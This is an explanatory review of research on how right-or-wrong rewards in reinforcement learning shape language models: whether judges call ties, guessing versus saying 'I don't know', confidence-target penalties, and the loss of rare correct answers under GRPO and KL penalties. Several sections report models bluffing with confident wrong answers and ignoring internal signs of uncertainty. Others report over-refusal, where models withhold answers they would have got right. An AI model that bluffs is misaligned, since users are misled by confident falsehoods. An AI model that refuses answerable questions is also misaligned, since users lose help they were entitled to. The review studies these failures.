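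The closest evidence on tie verdicts comes from Ai and colleagues, who trained the small model Qwen3-8B on human verdicts that included ties. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a chosen output relative to rejected ones. When annotators called a tie, "tie" was the chosen output. Recall on ties rose from 5.8% to 20.5% when the advertisements carried a "sponsored" label, and from 22.3% to 52.5% when they didn't. Training a judge to match human labels can therefore make it recognize more ties. But this method doesn't use an accuracy reward, and Ai and colleagues also adjusted the number of tie examples to balance the training data.

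Low tie rates in existing models also don't establish whether accuracy rewards suppress ties. When Ai and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two versions of an answer with a labelled advertisement it preferred overall, it called a tie only 0.4% of the time. They also asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer, which was the same in both. GPT-5.4 called a tie on 0.8% of those comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 70%. The two models differ in too many ways for this gap to show the effect of an accuracy reward.

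Model size and prompting also affect how often models call ties. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), larger models called fewer ties than smaller ones. Mistral-7B called ties on up to 92% of comparisons when the prompt asked for written reasoning, while people called ties on 14% to 18%.

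## Abstaining and saying "I don't know"

Under an accuracy reward, a model that says "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, even if it had no way of knowing the right one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this fact to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank scores no better than a mistake.

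### Why any guess beats a blank

Let $c$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Under an accuracy reward, guessing earns $c$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $c$ is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and is right 10% of the time. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy places the second model higher, with 64% against 60%, even though it gives 360 wrong answers and the first gives none.

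*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, proves that abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer key. The proof assumes that the key accepts at least one answer the model could give, so some answer must have a chance above zero of being right, while an abstention has none.

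Some questions have no right answer, such as a word problem with a missing number. A guess and an abstention both score 0 on such a question, so an accuracy reward does not favor guessing on that question.

### How benchmarks score abstentions

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software bugs, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken fix.

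The exception is WildBench, in which other models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a hallucination.

Some tests do reward abstaining. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests rarely feature on the main leaderboards, and Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of them won't help while the main tests still reward guessing. Their survey shows how the benchmarks score abstentions, but it doesn't measure how much that scoring influences what developers build.

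### Confidence targets

The usual remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model with a chance $c$ of being right then expects to earn

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when $c$ is above $t$, so $t$ is the confidence target. A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. With a target of 0.75, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, so the model does better to abstain. An accuracy reward has a target of 0.

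Giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error produces the same threshold. If an abstention earns 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of earning 1.

When a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong guess at the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The same model can then guess more or less readily depending on the penalty for errors.

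### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics with four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent.

In the table, each arrow runs from the ordinary model to the model with this check. The error rates are differences between published scores, so they are approximate.

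| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Errors, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed a third to two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

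Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for that setting Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains at zero penalty therefore come from a second attempt, not from abstaining.

A hidden penalty of 1 would also have favoured the check, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the questions didn't mention scoring. But an open rubric lets the model itself adapt. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question told it to guess, so it had been holding back answers that were often right.

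The models didn't adapt enough when errors carried large penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check and would have done better by abstaining every time.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how a leaderboard can rank the less reliable one higher. Without a rubric, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were told in the question to guess, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

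Newer models can be highly accurate and still bluff often. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten rather than abstaining. With those figures, its total score would be positive with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer and negative with a penalty of 3.

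### What one training step does

Suppose a GRPO group has two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. Under an accuracy reward, each abstention gets the same advantage as an error, −0.58, as in the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight.

With a confidence target of 0.75, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, an error gets −3 and an abstention gets 0. The mean reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.79, so an abstention now has a normalized reward of 1.25 / 1.79 = +0.70. The last column shows a target of 0.1, where the penalty for an error is only 0.11.

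| Response | Accuracy reward | Target 0.75 | Target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | +1.73 | +1.26 | +1.72 |
| Wrong (4) | −0.58 | −0.98 | −0.65 |
| Abstention (2) | −0.58 | +0.70 | −0.42 |

One third of the answers in this group are correct, so training makes abstaining more likely with a target of 0.75, which is above that share, and less likely with a target of 0.1, which is below it. Correct answers get the largest advantage under either target, so the model can keep learning to solve the problem.

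### What accuracy training does to abstention

The clearest evidence comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025). Wei, Yang and colleagues trained copies of the same models on factual questions with GRPO and changed only the reward. One version gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which under GRPO produces the same advantages as an accuracy reward of 1 or 0. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5.

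The table gives averages over four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. In the lower half, the model could also read documents retrieved for each question.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
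| With documents, accuracy reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Accuracy training almost eliminated abstention, both with and without documents. Without documents, correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.2, so the model gained about one correct answer for every two new errors. With documents, errors fell because the model got better at finding the answer, though it still guessed whenever it couldn't find one.

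The effect also extends to questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics with an accuracy reward. They then gave the models problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the trained models wrote "I don't know" at most 8% of the time.

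The training set contained only answerable problems, so saying "I don't know" never earned a reward. The models learned to avoid it, even on problems where it would have been the right response.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when asking what dose of a drug to give it. Two reasoning models abstained on these questions 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less often even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy.

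That comparison can't isolate the reward's effect, because both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer by comparing versions of Tulu 3 saved after each stage of training. In most categories, the model abstained more often after imitation training and preference tuning, then less often after RLVR. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply during imitation training, before any accuracy reward.

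When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention on unanswerable questions stayed the same or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway.

A model can fail to abstain even when it has information that should make it do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't express this distinction in their answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models just before the first token of a reply. They compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention.

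This gap was usually larger for answerable questions, so it helped indicate which questions the models could answer. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones (range 11% to 41%). A small classifier trained on the relevant internal activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding whether to answer. This fits the idea that models have learned to ignore internal signs that they can't answer, but it doesn't show that accuracy rewards are the cause.

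### Putting "I don't know" in the answer key

Shi and colleagues restored much of the lost abstention without adding a penalty to the reward, which was still 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and made "I don't know" the correct answer to those. On the unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate rose from 8% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose only from 0% to 4%.

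The improvement carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens live. But while this method teaches a model to recognize unanswerable questions, it doesn't teach it to abstain when it is unsure. "I don't know" still earns nothing on a problem that clearly has an answer, so the model is rewarded more on average for guessing, however poor its chances are.

If a model can't distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones, it maximizes its expected reward by abstaining when the chance that the problem has no answer is higher than the chance that its answer is right. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to a hard problem being unanswerable and a 5% chance to solving it. Abstaining then has twice the expected reward of answering, even though the problem probably has a solution. This may help explain why accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems fell by 3 to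 10 percentage points in all four models, although results from so few problems are noisy.

### Fixed penalties and over-refusal

A fixed penalty addresses uncertainty directly, but it applies one confidence target to every user. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with documents, the three-level reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than the accuracy reward and 28.9 points fewer errors. The three-level reward is better if an error does more than 0.27 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.21. Someone who only wants ideas to check, and loses little from a wrong one, would be better off with the model that always guesses.

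The loss of correct answers is larger on hard questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B without documents got 13.2% right after accuracy training and only 3.6% after training with the three-level reward. With the three-level reward, it abstained on 91% of the questions and got 5.3% wrong, compared with 84.8% wrong after accuracy training. Whether this counts as over-refusal again depends on how harmful an error is.

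A penalty for wrong answers can also suppress correct ones when the model's confidence doesn't distinguish between them. If 40% of its answers are correct and all of them get the same low confidence, a confidence target of 0.75 makes it best to abstain on every question, so the model withholds all the correct answers along with the errors.

Older methods based on imitation can make models even more cautious. One of them, R-Tuning, finds training questions that the model gets wrong and teaches it to respond to them by expressing uncertainty. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) found that using R-Tuning on one kind of factual question cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on science exam questions from 65.3% to 14.6%.

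An and Xu instead sample ten answers to each question. They reward the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten have the same meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward encourages correct answers. With "unsure" answers counted as abstentions, accuracy on the science questions was 52.4%. But agreement is an imperfect guide to correctness, because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

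*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) also uses the other responses in a GRPO group as a sign of confidence, and adjusts the reward for abstaining accordingly. This method beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

### Asking for caution in the prompt

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure can produce too much caution or very little, depending on the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure topics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

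Zong and colleagues tested whether the models abstained on the right questions by asking for a best guess after each abstention. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 mini abstained on 53% of the questions it would have answered correctly.

They then gave the models an explicit scoring rule (1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for an abstention), asked them to state their confidence, and added general principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini now answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of the answers it would have got right.

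Those rewards imply a confidence target of 0.7, since answering with confidence $c$ earns $2c - 1$ on average and abstaining earns 0.4. A model that followed the target exactly would be right on at least 70% of the questions it answered. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%, so the prompt made it more selective, but not enough to meet the target.

### Training a model to follow a stated target

Developers could put a confidence target in the prompt during training and set the penalty to match, so that one model could serve users who need different levels of reliability. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did this with GRPO, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the target. Its developers thought this was because learning many thresholds at once is difficult, and other researchers argued that a single model lacked the capacity.

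*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a different cause. Most GRPO groups contain only one or two distinct rewards. The model learns nothing from a group with one, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size, just as it cancels class weights.

In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the target $t$. These cancel out on average when the model is right half the time, so such groups push it towards a threshold of 50% even if the prompt asks for 90%. Without the division, a right answer gets +0.875 and a wrong one gets −0.875 × $t/(1-t)$, which cancel out on average when the chance of being right is $t$.

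He and colleagues therefore left out the division in their method, RLEC. Without it, the wrong answer in this group gets −7.9 at a target of 0.9, and a few such responses can dominate an update. To address this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$. This factor is the same for correct answers, errors and abstentions, so it doesn't move the threshold. They raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, which kept the penalties large while the model was learning to tell the targets apart and reduced them later for stability.

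A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions, with stated targets between 0 and 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with an accuracy reward, a fixed three-level reward or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the target.

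Two further tests support the explanation. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. It did the same when they left out the division but kept $b$ at 1 throughout. Removing the division was therefore necessary but not sufficient to make the model's behavior vary with the target.

When the prompt asked for 90% accuracy, the highest target, the model was right on only about 81% of its answers. It did better on competition mathematics, where accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, even with targets only one percentage point apart.

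RLEC was much less successful at factual recall. A larger version with 30 billion parameters could correctly answer only 8.3% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Across the ten accuracy targets from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 0.368. The average shortfall would have been about 0.375 if accuracy had stayed at 8.3% at every target, so the model had learned almost nothing about which of its answers were right.

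The model abstained more often than one trained for accuracy alone, which raised its average score from −0.309 to −0.132. On AA-Omniscience, its score rose from −0.198 to −0.015. Both scores were still below the 0 it would have received by always abstaining.

### Guessing that begins in pretraining

Accuracy rewards can't fully explain guessing, because models guess before they receive any. Kalai and colleagues make this point and trace the first errors to pretraining, which would produce errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods.

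Their argument uses a language model to test whether statements are true, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They apply this test to an even mix of true statements and random false ones. When the model writes, its rate of false statements must be at least about twice the test's error rate. This result requires the model to be roughly calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it, and possible false statements to far outnumber true ones.

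Birthdays meet both conditions. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern reveals the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. The test therefore can't separate true birthdays from false ones, and the model must sometimes produce false ones.

According to a related theorem, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get national capitals wrong, because those appear in the text many times. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, so pretraining wouldn't produce it.

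The results from Wei and colleagues give a rough idea of how many wrong answers an accuracy reward adds. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.1% of the questions wrongly before they trained it, and accuracy training raised this to 63.3%. Most of the errors therefore existed beforehand, but they don't all come from predicting text, because the starting model had also had other training after pretraining. The three-level reward cut the errors to 20.5%, which shows that later training can remove much of the guessing if the reward makes an abstention worth more than an error.

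## Why a right-or-wrong reward favours the commonest of several correct answers

An accuracy reward encourages a model to guess, and penalizing errors can remove that incentive. The reward gives no similar incentive to drop correct answers when a question has several. If the question asks for a country that borders Germany, "France", "Poland" and "Luxembourg" each earn 1. A model can therefore keep giving all three without lowering its reward, but training can still eliminate the rarer ones.

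### A tie between all fully correct models

Every model that is always right scores 1, even if it only ever answers "France". Dymetman calls this the degeneracy of binary rewards. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that each of these models is a stationary point, which means the reward does not push training away from it. An accuracy reward will therefore never bring back "Luxembourg" in a model that has lost it but is always right.

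Maximizing reward alone collapses a model's distribution when one answer has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this collapse is unavoidable, but when several answers share the highest reward, it is only one of infinitely many optima. If the distribution still collapses, something other than the reward must cause it.

### What a KL penalty selects

Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The probabilities of the correct answers add up to 0.50, so the filtered model doubles each of them and sets the other two to zero, giving (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

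Among all the models that are always right, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model. If $A$ is the reference model's total probability of a correct answer, the KL divergence of an always-right model from the reference is

$$\ln\frac{1}{A} + \text{its divergence from the filtered model}.$$

The first term is the same for every such model, and the second term is zero only for the filtered model. Here the filtered model has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, while a model that always gives the second answer has a divergence of ln(1/0.22), or 1.51. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, they score 0.93 and 0.85 after the penalty. Any positive β therefore breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model.

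The best model at a given β still makes some errors, because removing them completely would increase the penalty more than the reward. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum multiplies each correct answer's reference probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

| Penalty β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Both wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
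| 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.007 |
| Limit as β shrinks to 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |

Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely but keeps the correct answers in the ratio 10:22:18. A less accurate reference model needs a weaker penalty to reach the same accuracy. For the optimum to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, and about 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time.

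### Whether the objective is "designed to mode collapse"

This result seems to contradict the title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The paper's argument covers two cases that need different settings.

In the first case, already covered, unequal rewards and a weak penalty leave effectively one answer. This can't happen between two correct answers under a pure accuracy reward, but it can if developers add small bonuses for format or length.

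In the second case, the answers have equal rewards but unequal probabilities under the reference model. The optimum preserves the reference model's ratios at every β, so an answer that starts out 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. The paper counts an optimum as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, an optimum that raises "France" from 40% to 80% and "Luxembourg" from 2% to 4% has collapsed, although it has lost no diversity relative to the filtered model. With a 0/1 reward, the penalized objective preserves an existing imbalance but doesn't add to it.

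When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can also upset the balance between correct answers. Two correct answers become equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one gets a bonus of β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities without it. France is 20 times as likely as Luxembourg without a bonus, so with β at 0.001, Luxembourg would need 0.001 × ln 20, or about 0.003, to draw level. A bonus of 0.006 would make Luxembourg about 20 times as likely as France.

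One of the paper's experiments suggests that the optimum isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random number, 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which had been more likely before training, but some settled on 2. The optimum can't explain those runs, because with equal rewards 1 would still be more likely. Something in the training process itself must have eliminated one of two equally good answers.

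### When the model can't represent the filtered model

The optimum in the table assumes that a model can take on any set of probabilities, but Dymetman argues that a real language model often can't. Learning to give one correct response is easy, since the model only has to make one token nearly certain at each step. Keeping every correct response in proportion is harder, because the model has to coordinate the probabilities at every point where the responses branch.

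If training can't reach the filtered model, a weak penalty favours accuracy over variety among the models it can reach. Dymetman compares two candidates for the five-answer example. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their filtered proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the first scores higher, 0.886 to 0.858. At β = 0.01, the second scores higher, 0.968 to 0.926. The order reverses at a β of about 0.06.

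Dymetman then trained a tiny bigram model to produce sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. A bigram model chooses each symbol using only the one before it, so it can't match the last symbol to the first directly, but it can still succeed by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2 the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six correct sequences, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, had almost none in either case.

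The bigram restriction explains the loss of six of the nine sequences, but not why 000 displaces the other two. A bigram model that is always right can produce at most three of the nine, because the middle symbol determines the last one and therefore the first. A model that kept all three in their reference proportions would be just as accurate and have a smaller KL penalty.

The final step must therefore come from the training process. Dymetman also reports that a model without the restriction collapsed when the penalty was weak, even though it could have represented the filtered model exactly. It collapsed much less when training started from a model already trained with a moderate penalty.

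*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of rare correct answers to the direction of the KL divergence. Training with a KL penalty amounts to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the optimum of the penalized objective. This divergence averages over the trained model's own responses, so it heavily penalizes wrong answers but can penalize the omission of correct ones only slightly. A model that always gives the second of the five answers has a reverse KL divergence of only ln(1/0.44), or 0.82, from the filtered model. The forward KL divergence averages over the filtered model's answers instead, and is infinite here because the trained model never gives two of them.

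Kruszewski and colleagues therefore train directly towards the filtered model, using a family of divergences that ranges between forward and reverse KL. They can't use reverse KL itself because, as Dymetman points out, it is infinite for any model with even a slight chance of giving a wrong answer.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* rejects the general claim that reverse KL destroys variety. If a model is flexible enough to match its target, minimizing either forward or reverse KL will produce that match, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't match the target. The bigram model can't, and favouring coverage can leave it with low accuracy. The version closest to the filtered model in forward KL is right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model.

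### The head start of a common answer

Ordinary gradient training favours common answers even when a model can represent any mixture. As before, the push on an answer's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the correct answers have a total probability of $Z$, the average reward is also $Z$, so the push on correct answer $i$ is $p_i(1-Z)$. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which gives

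$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (1-Z)(p_i - p_j).$$

The log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities therefore grows at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. Sinha and colleagues prove a more general version that allows unequal rewards.

In the example of Germany's neighbours, the model starts with a probability of 0.40 on France, 0.08 on Poland and 0.02 on Luxembourg, and the other 0.50 is on wrong answers. The log-ratio of France to Luxembourg initially grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.19. The table continues the calculation, with the wrong answers treated as a single answer.

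| Stage | France | Poland | Luxembourg | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| Wrong answers down to 10% | 82% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Wrong answers down to 1% | 96% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Filtered model | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

The probability of Luxembourg rises slightly at first, as the wrong answers lose probability, and then falls to a quarter of its starting level, even though the answer is always correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies all the average pushes for a question by the same number, so it changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

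An answer can also start out more common because more paths lead to it. Sinha and colleagues trained a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model reached both early in training, but under GRPO it eventually went to the endpoint with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour.

These results depend on how training changes the probabilities. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) find that under replicator dynamics, GRPO keeps the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers constant, as in the earlier example of a tie. They find that STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, still lets the most common solution take over under the same dynamics.

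The collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable therefore depends on the optimization algorithm. Their proof also assumes that each complete answer has its own logit. But a language model's responses share parameters, so reinforcing one solution can also make similar ones more likely. The head start probably exists in real models, but we can't calculate its size from the equation.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, if training reinforces every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. The paper calls this a "reinforcement bias". Filtering has the same effect: France gains 40 percentage points and Luxembourg only 2, yet France remains 20 times as likely. Training concentrates probability more than filtering does only if the common answer gains more than its proportional share.

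### Correct answers that the sample misses

The equations so far use averages, but a real update depends on a small group of responses. A solution with probability 0.02 is missing from 85% of groups of eight (0.98^8) and 27% of groups of 64.

Suppose the model has reached the second row of the table, and a group contains "France" seven times and one wrong answer. GRPO raises the logit of "France" and lowers that of the wrong answer, which makes the model more accurate overall. The logits of "Poland" and "Luxembourg", which are also correct, don't change, because neither answer is in the group and the advantages sum to zero. Their probabilities still fall, because the higher logit for "France" increases the total by which softmax divides.

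If Luxembourg does appear, it gets the same advantage as each "France", so on average sampling adds no bias of its own. But it does add random drift, which is more likely to eliminate a rare answer than to make it the only one left. If only drift changed the ratios between correct answers, and it continued until one was left, each answer's chance of being that one would equal its initial share of the total probability of correct answers, which is 80% for France and 4% for Luxembourg. In practice, drift slows as the model improves, because a group in which every response is correct produces no update.

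Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this drift in a small simulation with three correct outputs. When all the outputs started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct one happened to appear most often, until it dominated. The same drift could explain the training runs that settled on 2.

They also say that an answer "cannot recover" if its probability is well below one divided by the group size. This is too absolute, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 still appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight. But if training returns to a question only a few times, such an answer will probably never appear.

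### Why medium-sized groups can be the worst

Larger groups miss fewer rare answers, but very small groups often change nothing because all their responses get the same reward. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group does produce an update but contains no example of a particular rare solution. If the model is right with probability $\mu$, gives the rare solution with probability $\tau$, and produces $N$ responses per group, the chance is

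$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is missing. The other two remove the groups that produce no update, because every response is right or every response is wrong. For a solution with a probability of 0.02, the formula gives:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 50% of the time | 48% | 81% | 84% | 72% | 27% |
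| Model right 90% of the time | 18% | 32% | 49% | 59% | 27% |

The risk peaks at a group size of 6 in the first row and about 17 in the second. Both are close to the sizes that developers commonly use.

Plyusov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. They also measured what share of the initial probability of a correct answer belonged to correct answers that hadn't become less likely. This share stayed high with small and very large groups but collapsed at sizes in between. The sizes at which it collapsed depend on the starting probabilities, so they don't show which sizes are risky for a language model.

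They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, as the theory suggests. Correct solutions that were rare before training also lost the most likelihood at that size. Plyusov and colleagues attribute the good result for groups of two to slow learning, because few of those groups produce an update. But pass@1 more than tripled with groups of two and ended only about one percentage point lower than with groups of eight, which is hard to reconcile with slow learning.

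Pass@k can fall even when a question has no alternative solutions for the model to lose. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one accepted path each, and GRPO still reduced pass@k at large k. The models must have stopped finding that path in some of the mazes.

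## Rare correct solutions in reasoning training: experiments and remedies

Training on mathematics problems with an accuracy reward reliably improves a model's first answer. Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to find out whether the model also stops solving some problems it could solve before. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

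The table follows one run, in which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

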